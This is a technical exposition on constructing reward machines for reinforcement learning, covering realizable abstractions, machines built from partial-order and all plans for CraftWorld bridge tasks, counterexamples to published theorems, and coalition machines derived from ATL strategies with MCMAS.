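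Monitoring the partial-order plan during execution gave significantly better results in the Minecraft-like grid, but the agent still didn't learn high-quality policies. The method works backwards from the goal to compute what must be true before each remaining part of the plan. For the plan "get-wood, get-iron, use-factory", the last action needs both wood and iron, the last two actions need only wood, and the whole plan needs nothing. After every step, the program picks the shortest remaining part whose conditions hold. If the agent has iron but its wood has turned into a plank, only the whole plan qualifies, so the agent goes back for more wood.

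### What it would take to check safety

The 2026 paper assumes without testing that its abstractions are safe, and acknowledges that a useful safe abstraction may not exist. The abstraction has to be small enough for a model checker to handle but detailed enough to produce an informative reward machine. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since an abstraction in which nothing ever changes is safe but useless. Varricchione and colleagues argue that writing a useful abstraction is no harder than writing a planning domain, which is plausible but doesn't show that either the abstraction or the planning domain is correct.

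If the environment is finite and its transition probabilities are known, existing algorithms can check each high-level transition. They compute whether some policy reaches the right label with probability 1 from every real state with the starting label. But in that case, the same kind of algorithm could compute a policy for the task, so the agent wouldn't have to learn one.

Otherwise, someone has to train a policy for each transition and test it. If training fails, the transition may still be possible, because the algorithm may not have found the right policy. If training succeeds, the tests can't establish a probability of exactly 1. Even 299 successful runs in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1% for the starting states used.

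Goal-adequacy is even harder to check because its definition refers to the best policy in the real environment, and someone who already had that policy would not need the reward machine.

### Allowing for errors

A condition that tolerates small errors is easier to meet and to test. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, divide the real states into blocks, one for each abstract state. For each abstract action in a block, the abstraction predicts a reward Ṽ and a discounted probability h̃(b′) of moving to each other block b′. The action is (α, β)-realizable if a single policy achieves nearly as much from every real state s in which the agent can enter the block from a given previous block:

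- (1 − γ) · (Ṽ − V(s)) ≤ α
- h̃(b′) − h(b′ | s) ≤ β for every other block b′

Here V(s) and h(b′ | s) are the reward and the discounted probability that the policy actually achieves. In one example with γ = 0.95, the abstraction predicts 0.6 for moving to a certain block. The move takes 11 steps from one entry point, which gives 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57, and 21 steps from another, which gives about 0.34. With β = 0.09, only the first is close enough to 0.6, so the action fails the condition.

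This definition handles two of the earlier problems better than safety does. It covers only the states where the agent can enter a block, so a pit in the middle of a block doesn't violate the definition. A policy also ends as soon as the agent leaves the block. If standing on a decoration is a block of its own, walking over the decoration leads to the wrong block and doesn't count as reaching the coffee.

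An abstraction that predicts zero for everything is realizable too, so Cipollone and colleagues add a second condition. An abstraction is admissible if, for everything a real policy can achieve within a block, some abstract action promises at least as much. A bridge abstraction without grass can be realizable, but it isn't admissible. The two conditions play roughly the same roles as safety and goal-adequacy. If both hold, carrying out the best abstract policy loses at most

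ε = (α(1 − γ̄) + βn) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

compared with the best real policy, where n is the number of blocks and γ̄ is the abstraction's own discount factor. The bound is useful only for tiny errors. With three blocks, α = 0, β = 0.09 and both discount factors at 0.95, it is 2,160, although no policy can earn more than 20 when the reward is at most 1 per step.

Finding a policy for one abstract action means solving a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises the reward within the block while reaching each other block with at least the predicted probability minus β. There is one such problem for every combination of previous block, current block and abstract action. Existing algorithms can solve these problems from experience, but testing a whole abstraction this way means learning a policy for every combination, including those that no plan uses. The learning algorithm in the same paper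 avoids some of this work by trying the most promising combinations first. It also lowers predicted rewards that turn out to be too high, but it can't redraw the blocks.

### Learning the abstraction from experience

In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) measure the success of each step before they plan with it. They start with a map of rooms and doors but don't know what happens inside the rooms, which contain moving adversaries. For each room and exit, the agent learns a policy for reaching that exit while avoiding bad states, and a policy that passes through a bad state counts as a failure.

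A planner then chooses which exit to take from each room. The agent has already learned all the policies by the time planning starts, so the planner doesn't produce a reward machine. Its model has one state for each way of entering a room, and the probability of each transition is the discounted success probability of the corresponding policy. If a route passes through three rooms with values of 0.9 each, its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the planner chooses it over a route through one room with a value of 0.7. Someone still has to supply the map, and a missing door could hide a better route, just as missing grass does.

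The real rooms are too complex for computing these values directly, so the method computes them in a small learned model of the room. The transition loss L measures how far the model's transition probabilities are from the real ones, on average over the states that the policy visits. The difference between the real value and the model's value at the start of an episode is at most

L · T / (1 − γ)

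where T is the average length of an episode. To estimate L, the program records the probability that the model gave to each observed transition and subtracts the average from 1. About 15,000 transitions are enough to make this estimate plus 0.01 an upper bound on L with 95% confidence.

The loss estimates ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in a version of the video game Doom. With γ = 0.99, even the lowest estimate gives a bound of at least 32, while the values lie between 0 and 1, so the formal guarantee doesn't constrain the results in these experiments. This is partly because the estimate is too high when the environment is random. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin gives each observed outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 even though the true loss is 0.

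A second theorem extends the guarantee to the whole map. It requires training in each room to cover the states the agent will encounter when moving between rooms, and it contains a constant of unspecified size.

Comparing the model's predictions directly with 30 test runs per setting is more informative:

| Environment | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
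| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The predictions were close in Doom but too high in the grid world, by a factor of about 2 in the best case and more than 700 in the worst. Delgrange and colleagues consider the grid predictions consistent with the results because they lie between the observed value and the success rate in every setting, but that range is wide. The values are discounted and the success rates aren't, so the model may mainly have underestimated how long the agent takes to cross the map. For the larger grids, the team also reused policies and models trained with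 9 rooms, which saved training, without having measured their errors in the new maps.

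## Building the machine from plans

With an abstraction, the designer can leave the choice of steps to a planner, a program that searches for high-level actions leading to a goal. The resulting reward machine can include a single sequence of actions, every valid order of those actions, or every plan for the goal. A more permissive machine rewards more ways to complete the task, so the agent may find a better policy, but it usually needs longer to do so.

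### A machine from one plan

*Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 conference paper by Illanes, Yan and colleagues, gives the constructions for a single plan. Each planning action a has an event α(a), the set of propositions the agent observes on completing it. For a plan a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, the machine has states u₀ to uₙ₊₁. It moves from uᵢ to uᵢ₊₁ on α(aᵢ) and stays where it is on any other event. The last transition gives a reward of 1, and all others give 0.

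The machine built from the plan "get-wood, get-iron, use-factory" has four states. Like many handwritten machines, it imposes an unnecessary order, since getting iron doesn't count until the agent has wood.

A partial-order plan avoids this by including only the necessary ordering constraints. For the iron bridge, these are that get-wood and get-iron both come before use-factory. A complete order that respects the constraints is called a linearisation, and this plan has two. The machine's state is now the set of actions completed so far:

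t(u, σ) = u ∪ {a} if σ = α(a) and some linearisation begins with the actions in u followed by a; otherwise t(u, σ) = u

The agent receives a reward of 1 when the set contains every action in the plan. Three actions have eight subsets, but only five can occur, because the factory must come after both materials. These are the same five stages that the longer bridge formula produced: nothing, wood, iron, both, and finished. Here the planner found the recipe in the domain, so nobody had to write it into the task.

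Illanes and colleagues used an existing planner, Fast Downward, to find one good sequential plan quickly. They then solved a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem, to remove ordering constraints that the plan didn't need.

### Restricting the agent's choices

The machine also shows which high-level actions are worth trying. Illanes and colleagues used hierarchical reinforcement learning with two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns an option for each planning action. An option is a policy with a stopping condition, such as "walk until you have wood". At the upper level, a meta-controller learns which option to run next.

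In the main method, the meta-controller may choose only options that can advance the machine. With the iron-bridge machine, it can start with wood or iron but not with grass, the toolshed or the factory. Once the agent has wood, only the iron option remains, and after that only the factory. The meta-controller therefore only has to learn whether to get wood or iron first from the agent's current position.

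The experiments covered 60 combinations of goal and starting position in the office world, and 400 combinations of map, goal and starting position in the Minecraft-like grid. All agents began with options that already had a little training. The experiments compared the restricted agent with agents that got their reward from a sequential or partial-order plan but could choose any option, and with a naive agent that ran the options of a sequential plan in order.

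The restricted agent found good policies after very few steps and had the best results at the end of training. The naive agent also started well but soon stopped improving. The agents with a free choice of options needed up to ten times as many steps to match even the naive agent. A machine that gives a reward only for a finished plan gives the agent no feedback on the steps along the way, so most of the benefit here came from removing options.

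### What the restriction costs

A restriction can also remove the best policy. In their 2020 paper, Illanes and colleagues compare the best policies that different restrictions allow:

v(no restriction) ≥ v(any option) ≥ v(partial-order plan) ≥ v(sequential plan)

Here v is the expected return from a given starting state. The theorem assumes that a plan exists and that the planning domain is consistent with the environment. It holds because each restriction removes policies without adding any, so the best remaining policy can't be better than the best policy before the restriction.

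In the last office-world task from the previous section, the agent restricted to a partial-order plan learned much faster than the agent that could choose any option, but it settled about 10 steps from the optimum. The unrestricted agent eventually came within 5 steps, and plain Q-learning, which used no options, reached the optimum after 3.85 million training steps. The restricted agent's 70,000 training steps don't include its earlier practice with the options, which took three tasks of 5 million steps each. The unrestricted agent had the same practice, so the comparison between those two agents is fair.

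In the Minecraft-like grid, where the partial-order plan gave no advantage, a fixed sequence still gave reasonable results after very little training.

### Finding every plan

A partial-order plan can allow its steps to be done in different orders, but it commits the agent to one recipe. In the corridor from the previous section, a machine for the iron bridge makes the agent walk 15 steps, although it could build a rope bridge from wood and grass in 4. The iron plan would be better for an agent that starts next to the iron and the factory.

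Varricchione and colleagues therefore build the machine from all partial-order plans for the goal and call it a maximally permissive reward machine. Their algorithm finds the plans by working backwards:

1. It begins with two dummy steps. "Start" has the initial state as its effect, and "finish" has the goal as its precondition.
2. It picks a precondition that no step supplies yet and chooses an action that supplies it, either a new one or one already in the plan.
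3. If some other step would make that fact false too early, the algorithm places this step before the supplying action or after the action that needs the fact.
4. When every precondition has a supplier, it stores the plan, then returns to earlier choices and tries the alternatives.

For the bridge task, "finish" needs has-bridge, which either use-factory or use-toolshed can supply. The algorithm first chooses use-factory, which needs has-wood and has-iron. Only get-wood and get-iron supply these, so adding them completes the iron plan. The algorithm then goes back, chooses use-toolshed and finds the rope plan in the same way. Each plan has two linearisations, so there are four sequences.

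Step 3 matters when plans use up materials. Suppose the agent needs a bridge and a stick, and the workbench makes the stick from wood. Using the workbench removes the wood that the factory needs, so the algorithm must place the workbench step before the agent gets wood for the factory or after the agent has used the factory.

This example also shows a problem in the definitions. The agent has to get wood twice, once for each product. Varricchione and colleagues allow a plan to repeat actions, but they define the set of all plans using subsets of the domain's actions, so each action occurs at most once. Taken literally, this definition excludes every plan for making both a bridge and a stick. If repeats are allowed, the set can be infinite, and the algorithm would never finish. For example, an agent that has to get from one room to another could go back and forth any number of times before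 stopping there. None of the published tasks needs a repeated action, so the problem doesn't affect the experiments.

### The nine-state bridge machine

Apart from the goal state, each state of the new machine is a history of the high-level states (sets of true facts) reached by some point before the end of one of the four sequences. For example, the history after "get-wood, get-iron" is ∅, {wood}, {wood, iron}. The four sequences produce eight different histories, so the machine has nine states including the goal.

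| State | History | Events that lead on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | wood → 2, iron → 3, grass → 4 |
| 2 | ∅, {wood} | iron → 5, grass → 6 |
| 3 | ∅, {iron} | wood → 7 |
| 4 | ∅, {grass} | wood → 8 |
| 5 | ∅, {wood}, {wood, iron} | factory → 9 |
| 6 | ∅, {wood}, {wood, grass} | toolshed → 9 |
| 7 | ∅, {iron}, {wood, iron} | factory → 9 |
| 8 | ∅, {grass}, {wood, grass} | toolshed → 9 |
| 9 | goal | – |

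An event lists the effects of an action, so the factory event is {has-bridge⁺, has-wood⁻, has-iron⁻}. The machine applies these changes to the last set in its history and adds the resulting set to the end. If the longer history still belongs to one of the plans, the machine moves to it. If the goal is now true, the machine moves to state 9. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

The reward is −1 for every step until the machine reaches the goal, and 0 for the step that reaches it. The discount factor is 1, so completing the task in N steps gives a return of −(N − 1). In the corridor, the return is −3 by the rope bridge and −14 by the iron bridge.

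A reward of 1 at the goal with γ below 1 also favours speed, but it doesn't always minimise the expected number of steps. Illanes and colleagues state as a theorem that it does, which is true in deterministic environments but can fail when durations are random. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes either 1 or 21 with equal probability, for an average of 11. With γ = 0.9, the first route returns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the second returns (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2, or about 0.56, so the agent prefers the route that is slower on average. With −1 per step and no discounting, the expected returns are −9 and −10, so the agent prefers the first route.

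The penalty also helps with exploration. If all entries in the Q-table start at 0, trying an action lowers its entry, which makes untried actions look better. If the reward were 0 until the goal, the table wouldn't change until the agent first succeeded.

### The two theorems

Varricchione and colleagues prove two results. The first covers machines for the same task that give a non-negative reward only at the end. From every starting state, the best policy for the machine with all plans should do at least as well as the best policy for a machine with one partial-order plan. That policy should do at least as well as the best one for a machine with a single sequential plan.

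The second theorem is the guarantee from the previous section that, in goal-adequate domains, the best policy for the machine with all plans reaches the goal in the fewest possible real actions.

The proof of the first theorem resembles the argument about hierarchies, since any policy that an agent can learn with a smaller machine, it can also learn with a larger one. But Illanes and colleagues compared different sets of policies under the same reward, whereas here the reward comes from the machine, so changing the machine can also change how much reward a policy earns. The proof must therefore also show that no policy earns less with the larger machine, which is not always true.

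In an example corridor, the agent automatically picks up whatever it passes. It starts at 0, with wood at 1, grass at 3, iron at 4, the factory at 5 and the toolshed at −20. With the machine for the iron plan, the agent picks up wood, passes the grass, picks up iron and reaches the factory after 5 steps. The machine ignores grass because it isn't part of this plan, and the return is −4.

In the nine-state machine, the wood leads to state 2 and the grass to state 6, where the next step is the toolshed. The iron triggers no transition, because no plan includes wood, grass and iron together. If the factory doesn't trigger one either, as the table suggests, the agent has to go back to the toolshed, which takes 26 steps in all and gives a return of −25. The agent can't avoid this, because every route to the iron passes the wood and then the grass. Both theorems fail in this corridor even though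 the domain is goal-adequate, since the fastest policy passes through the steps of the iron plan in the right order.

The formal definition also allows a broader reading, in which any event that makes the goal true leads to state 9. Under this reading, the factory event would change the machine's last set from {wood, grass} to {grass, bridge}, which includes the bridge, so the return would again be −4.

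This reading works for the bridge task but not for every task with two goals. Suppose the agent also needs a lamp, which lies at position 6. The factory event no longer makes the whole goal true, and it doesn't continue the rope plan, so the machine ignores it. When the agent picks up the lamp one step later, the machine records {wood, grass, lamp}. The agent now has a bridge and a lamp, but the machine's record omits the bridge. A machine for the iron plan and the lamp would have finished here with a return of −5.

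The theorems can therefore be relied on only if the best route for one plan doesn't trigger events that move the machine into another plan. In an open grid, an agent can usually walk around a patch of grass with about two extra steps, so experiments there would hardly reveal the problem. The problem is more serious in environments with narrow passages.

One repair would make the machine's state the set of facts that are currently true and update it on every event. The bridge task would again need nine states, eight for the combinations of wood, iron and grass and one for the goal. In the corridor, this machine would pass through {wood}, {wood, grass} and {wood, grass, iron} and reach the goal at the factory after 5 steps.

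### What the plans are for

The second theorem guarantees the fastest policy, but a much simpler machine, the two-state one built from the formula F bridge, also yields it. If this machine gives a reward of −1 per step until the bridge exists, its best policy is by definition the fastest way to build a bridge, even if the domain omits that way. In this sense it is more permissive than any machine built from plans.

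The larger machine can therefore have an advantage only in learning. Its intermediate states track the agent's progress, and methods that share experience or train an option for each step can use them. Experiments are needed to determine whether they help enough to justify the extra states.

### The CraftWorld experiments

Varricchione and colleagues tested three tasks in CraftWorld, their name for the Minecraft-like grid. In the bridge task, the agent must build either kind of bridge. In the gold task, it must use a bridge to collect gold. In the gold-or-gem task, it can either do that or collect a gem with an axe, which it makes by turning wood into a stick at the workbench and combining the stick with iron at the toolshed.

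| Task | Partial-order plans | Sequences | States of the machine with all plans | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gold | 2 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Gold or gem | 3 | 7 | 20 | 11 |

The state counts follow from the construction. In the last column, histories that end in the same set of facts count as a single state. For example, states 5 and 7 of the bridge machine, which behave identically, are counted as one.

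Varricchione and colleagues used ten maps of 41 × 41 cells for each task. On each map, they trained one agent with all plans, one with each partial-order plan, and one with each sequence, for a total of 250 agents. Each agent trained with Q-learning for 10 million steps, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. They tested it every 10,000 steps from five fixed starting positions.

In all three tasks, agents with all plans reached a higher median reward than agents with one partial-order plan, which did better than agents with one sequence. The first theorem predicts this order. However, agents with all plans converged more slowly than the others, most noticeably in the gold-or-gem task. Varricchione and colleagues conclude that their method is most useful when the quality of the final policy matters more than training time.

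The size of the advantage depends on two choices in the experimental design. First, the maps were selected so that different starting positions favour different plans. For instance, on the first bridge map, the iron bridge is quicker to build from the upper half and the rope bridge from the lower half. Second, the results of all single-plan agents were pooled, so the advantage is measured against a typical plan rather than the best one for each map.

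On one gold-or-gem map, the fastest plan from the starting position shown was to collect the gem. The agent trained on all plans and the agent trained only on the gem plan both did this in 60 steps. An agent that had to collect gold using a rope bridge needed 63 steps, and one that had to use an iron bridge still had not learned to complete the task after 10 million steps. Including all plans was no faster than using the best one, but it avoided limiting the agent to a plan it could not learn. A designer may not be able to identify such a plan in advance.

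The experiments don't show whether the intermediate states helped. Varricchione and colleagues did not test an agent without a reward machine, because earlier experiments had shown that such an agent can't learn an effective policy in CraftWorld. A two-state machine with the same penalty of −1 per step would have been a more informative baseline.

### Why learning slows down

Some of the slowdown comes from permissiveness itself, since an agent that can choose between a gem and two kinds of bridge has to learn enough about each to compare them. The rest may come from how the machine stores histories. A Q-learning agent that has wood and iron must learn the way to the factory twice, once for state 5 and once for state 7, although the order it collected them in no longer matters. On a 41 × 41 map, the 20-state machine has 33,620 pairs of cell and machine state, while the merged 11-state machine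 would have 18,491.

The difference grows rapidly with task length. For ten items in any order, there are 1,024 sets of items but almost 9.9 million histories. Merging is essential for tasks with many unordered steps, although the number of sets still grows exponentially.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) address both kinds of growth. In their main example, the agent must bring several boxes to a station, one at a time and in any order. They label each machine state with its distance from the start, the remaining subtasks and the current objective, then merge states with the same label.

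They then split each choice between subtasks into "coupled" states, one for each subtask, which the agent occupies at the same time. The agent learns one policy for each objective, such as "reach box 1" or "reach the station", and reuses it wherever that objective occurs, so with N boxes it needs only N + 1 policies. To choose the next box, it compares the shortest completions it has seen. In an example with two boxes, the shortest run that started with box 2 took 10 steps and the shortest that started with box 1 took 12, so the agent starts with box 2.

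In experiments, this method scaled better than existing algorithms for reward machines. But it stores only one number for each machine state, which suits a deterministic grid with a fixed starting position. On the CraftWorld maps, the best plan depends on where the agent starts, but a single number would be the same for the upper and lower halves. And if actions had random outcomes, the shortest run might have been short only by luck.

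Levina and colleagues also point out a limit on sharing experience between machine states. Once the agent has collected box 1, the box's cell is empty, and entering it no longer produces the event "box 1". A counterfactual update for a state in which box 1 has not yet been collected would then wrongly teach the agent that the cell is worthless. Counterfactual experience can therefore speed up learning in such tasks only if the agent restricts it to later machine states.

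### When there are too many plans

The number of plans can grow exponentially. If a product needs ten parts and the agent can get each part in two ways, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 partial-order plans, even before counting their linearisations. Varricchione and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because abstractions usually have few actions. For larger domains, they suggest top-k planning, which finds the k best plans instead of all of them. They hope to use it to choose a varied sample, so that a designer can balance policy quality against the number of plans.

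A related approach is top-quality planning, which finds every plan up to a given cost. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) describes an "unordered" version in which one plan can stand for all plans that use the same actions the same number of times. With a limit of three actions, the bridge task has four plans in the ordinary version and two in the unordered version, one for each kind of bridge. A second program could then relax each of these into a partial-order plan, as Illanes and colleagues did. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) notes that solutions to the unordered version can still be infinite, but that another variant, subset top-quality planning, always has a finite solution.

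All these methods rank plans by their cost in the abstraction, which may be only weakly related to their cost in the real environment. In the gold-or-gem task, if every planning action costs 1, both ways of getting gold cost 4 and the gem costs 5. A planner that returns the four lowest-cost sequences would return only gold plans, even though the gem was the fastest choice on the map described above. Requiring a varied sample of plans would help, as would estimating the real cost of each action from experience.

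Later work has not settled how many plans to include. In their 2026 course, Alechina and Logan list two ways to build a machine from a planning domain, using either a single plan or the set of all plans. In *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, Trapasso and Jonsson (2025) use a single partial-order plan to build a machine for each agent in a team.

### Permissive strategies without a list of plans

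Temporal logic research offers a way to be permissive without listing plans. In *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, Zhu and De Giacomo study an agent that must satisfy an LTLf formula however its environment reacts. A permissive strategy allows a set of actions for each history, rather than the single action of an ordinary strategy, and the agent must succeed whichever of them it picks at each step.

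For safety formulas, one permissive strategy can cover every successful strategy by allowing the agent to do anything that keeps it safe. No single permissive strategy is enough for a formula such as F b, which requires b to become true at some point. If the strategy allowed unlimited waiting, the agent could wait forever and fail, so it must limit the delay to some number of steps, m. But it then excludes strategies that succeed by waiting m + 1 steps.

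Zhu and De Giacomo solve this with two permissive strategies. They first compute the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can force success. A "deferring" strategy allows any action that keeps the agent in this region. A "non-deferring" strategy allows only actions that bring it closer to the goal. Together they cover exactly the successful strategies, provided the agent eventually switches from deferring to non-deferring.

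Both strategies come almost directly from the computation that finds an ordinary strategy. On 391 test problems that the software could solve within five minutes, computing the complete set took only slightly longer than computing one strategy. This extra computation is small compared with that needed to list plans, but the software must first translate the formula into a DFA, which can be very large.

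The same idea would prevent the failure in the corridor. In the bridge domain, an agent with wood and grass can still get iron and use the factory, so it remains in the winning region whichever materials it has picked up. A reward machine doesn't need the rule about switching either, because a penalty of −1 per step already discourages waiting. But the winning region shows only whether the agent can still succeed, not how many real steps it will need, so the agent would still have to learn which bridge is quicker to build.

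## Building the machine from a team strategy

A plan that treats a whole team as a single actor may require an agent to react to something it can't observe. Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) wrote their team machines by hand in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Varricchione and colleagues (2026) compute such machines from a game structure and a formula about what the team can achieve. A model checker finds a strategy in which each agent acts only on what it can observe, and a short construction turns this strategy into a coalition machine, the reward machine for the whole team.

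### What a team can ensure

The formulas come from alternating-time temporal logic, ATL, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed for systems with several agents. Unlike LTL formulas, which describe runs, they describe what a group of agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state if the agents in A have a joint strategy that makes φ true of the run, whatever the other agents do.

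Hahn, Perez and colleagues illustrate this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Alternating-Time Logic* with two robots and a carriage on a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 0. If only robot 2 pushes, it moves the other way, and if both push or both wait, it stays where it is. When the carriage is at 0, robot 1 can't ensure that the carriage ever reaches 1, because robot 2 can push whenever robot 1 pushes and wait whenever it waits. The two robots can ensure this together, since robot 1 can push while robot 2 waits.

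Varricchione and colleagues use only a small part of ATL, which they call Flat Cooperative ATL. In this fragment, A is always the whole team, and there are three kinds of task:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X ψ: the team can make ψ true in the next state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ: the team can keep φ true forever.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ U ψ: the team can make ψ true at some point and keep φ true until then.

φ and ψ may combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", but they can't contain temporal operators or further coalitions. The buttons task, getting agent 1 to the goal cell, is written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (true U goal). "Next" refers to the next state of the game structure, which the agents may need dozens of real moves to reach.

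Because the team includes every agent and each joint action in the game structure has only one outcome, a strategy produces exactly one high-level run from a given state.

### Acting alike in states that look alike

Robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting when the carriage is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2. *MARL with Reward Machines*, a lecture from Alechina and Logan's 2026 course, uses a version of the example in which robot 1 can't tell these two positions apart. The strategy still exists in principle, but the robot can't follow it because it doesn't know when to push.

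Requiring uniform strategies rules this out, because agent i's strategy Fᵢ must then satisfy Fᵢ(q) = Fᵢ(q′) whenever the agent can't distinguish states q and q′. This matters for learning because each agent will later train separately and can act only on its own observations.

Uniformity alone isn't enough. With the carriage at 0, "always wait" keeps it away from position 1 for the next step, and with the carriage at 2, "always push" does the same. Both strategies are uniform, but Robot 1 doesn't know which to use. ATL with limited observation therefore also requires one strategy to succeed from every state that the team can't distinguish from the current one.

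The 2026 paper and the lecture define this second condition differently. In the paper, a team can't distinguish two states if no member can, while in the lecture, it can't if even one member can't. Suppose the carriage is at position 0, robot 1 can't distinguish 0 from 2, and robot 2 can't distinguish 0 from 1. If both robots wait forever, the carriage never reaches position 1. The team can ensure this under the paper's definition, because the robots' combined observations show that the carriage is at 0. It can't under the lecture's definition, because robot 2's observations don't rule out that the carriage is already at 1.

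The paper's version is enough if all episodes start in the same known high-level state. It is also enough in the paper's setting, where no two high-level states have the same facts and each fact can be observed by at least one agent, so the agents' combined observations always identify the state.

Strategies in this method have no memory, so an agent's choice depends only on what it observes now. This excludes some strategies that a team could follow in practice, such as remembering a signal after it disappears. If agents with limited observation could remember everything, no algorithm could decide every ATL formula.

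### Finding a strategy

MCMAS is a free model checker for systems of several agents. Its input is a program that lists each agent's variables and actions, when the agent may take each action, and how its variables change (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, *MCMAS*, 2015). The program also specifies which parts of the environment each agent can observe, where the system starts, and which formulas to check. For the buttons game, the program could make the buttons part of the environment and let agent 1 observe the yellow and red ones.

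When the option for uniform strategies is on, MCMAS tries them one at a time. For each strategy, it restricts every agent to the chosen actions and checks whether the formula is true in the restricted game. It stops at the first strategy that works.

The buttons game has five yes-or-no choices: whether agent 1 presses yellow, whether agent 2 presses green, whether agent 2 presses red, whether agent 3 presses red, and whether agent 1 goes to the goal. In every other situation the agents can only wait. This gives 2⁵ = 32 uniform strategies, and the goal is reached from the start only if the agents take all five actions. The game doesn't really test uniformity, because waiting is agent 1's only option in the two states it cannot tell apart.

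To check φ U ψ under a given strategy, the program works backwards. It starts with the set of states where ψ is true. It then keeps adding states where φ is true and from which the team's action leads into the set, until nothing changes. With the successful strategy in the buttons game, the set grows like this:

1. the goal state;
2. the state with all three buttons down;
3. the state with yellow and green down;
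4. the state with yellow down;
5. the initial state.

The set now includes the initial state, so the formula is true there. If agent 3 never pressed red, the set would stop growing after the second line, and MCMAS would reject the strategy. For G φ, the program starts with all the states where φ is true and removes those where the team's action leads out of the set.

If no uniform strategy works, the formula is false and the method produces no machine. If several work, the result depends on which one MCMAS tries first. The search doesn't look for the shortest strategy, and the game structure contains no distances, so the chosen strategy may be slow in the real environment.

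### From a strategy to a machine

The next step is to write the strategy out as a witness, a graph of the states it passes through and the joint actions between them. For X ψ, the witness is a single step. For φ U ψ, it is a path that ends at the first state where ψ is true. For G φ, the run never ends, so the witness includes the run up to the first repeated state, then loops back to that state. For the robots that keep the carriage at position 0, the witness is one state with a "both wait" action leading back to it.

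The coalition machine has the same states as the witness, plus an error state u_err. Its transition function follows two rules:

- t(q, e) = q′ if the witness has an edge from q to q′ and e is the set of effects of that edge's joint action.
- t(q, e) = u_err if e makes φ false, for tasks of the form G φ or φ U ψ. There is one exception, at the last step of an "until" task.

The machine can't leave the error state. The published construction doesn't define what happens on any other event, but presumably the machine stays where it is, like the machines built from plans. The buttons task then gives this coalition machine:

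| State | Buttons down | Joint action in the witness | Event the machine reads | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | none | 1 presses yellow | {yellow⁺} | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | yellow | 2 presses green | {green⁺} | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ | yellow, green | 2 and 3 press red | {red⁺} | u₃ | 0 |
| u₃ | yellow, green, red | 1 goes to the goal | {goal⁺} | u₄ | 1 |
| u₄ | yellow, green, red | – | – | – | – |

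It also has an error state, which it can never enter because "true" can't become false.

The machine reads effects instead of high-level actions, so it can track the team's progress from the labels of the real environment. Its transitions don't depend on which agent caused an event, so if the map let agent 2 reach the yellow button first, the machine would still move to u₁.

The red button reveals a small gap in the definitions, which combine the effects of the agents' individual actions to get the effects of a joint action. Neither agent lowers the red wall by pressing alone, so "red" can't be an effect of either individual action. In the example, the effect is instead specified directly: the red wall goes down when both agents press. Anyone using the method for other tasks that require simultaneous actions would have to do the same.

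In a 2023 version of the work, Varricchione and colleagues found that their synthesised machines for this task and one other had fewer states than the handwritten ones of Neary and colleagues. They suggest that people writing a machine by hand may include information that the task doesn't need.

The construction assumes a fixed initial state. To remove this assumption, one can build a machine for each possible high-level starting state and add a new initial state that reads the current facts and moves to the corresponding machine.

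Combining the machine with the environment gives a Markov game with a reward machine, the team version of the product MDP. A joint policy for the buttons task would choose among 5³ = 125 combinations of moves in each of up to a million combinations of positions. With four unfinished machine states, a Q-table for the whole team would need up to 500 million entries. Splitting the coalition machine into individual machines avoids the need for this joint table.

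### Why a broken rule costs −1 in one case and 0 in the other

The rewards depend on the kind of formula:

| Task | Reward of 1 | Reward of −1 | Expected total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ψ | on completing the step | never | probability of completing it |
| φ U ψ | on reaching the last state of the witness | never | probability of reaching it |
| G φ | never | when φ first becomes false | minus the probability that φ becomes false |

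Breaking φ therefore brings a penalty of 1 under "always" and no penalty under "until". Varricchione and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but it makes the expected total reward correspond to a probability. They use this correspondence to relate the team's chance of success to its members' chances.

Suppose a team must deliver coffee without breaking a decoration. With one policy, it delivers the coffee in 60% of runs and breaks a decoration in the other 40%. With a second policy, it delivers the coffee in 50% of runs and wanders harmlessly in the rest. Under the published rule, the expected total rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first policy ranks higher because it completes the task more often. If breaking a decoration gave a reward of −1, the totals would be 0.2 and 0.5, and the second policy would rank higher.

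The formula treats both kinds of failure alike, so a reward that distinguishes them no longer measures how often the team succeeds, though some people may prefer the second policy, for example if the decorations are expensive. The rule doesn't encourage the team to break decorations, because the team can never earn the 1 from the error state. Hahn and colleagues also give 0 for a broken "until" condition. Alechina and Logan's lecture gives −1, so the table's equation between reward and probability doesn't hold for its machines.

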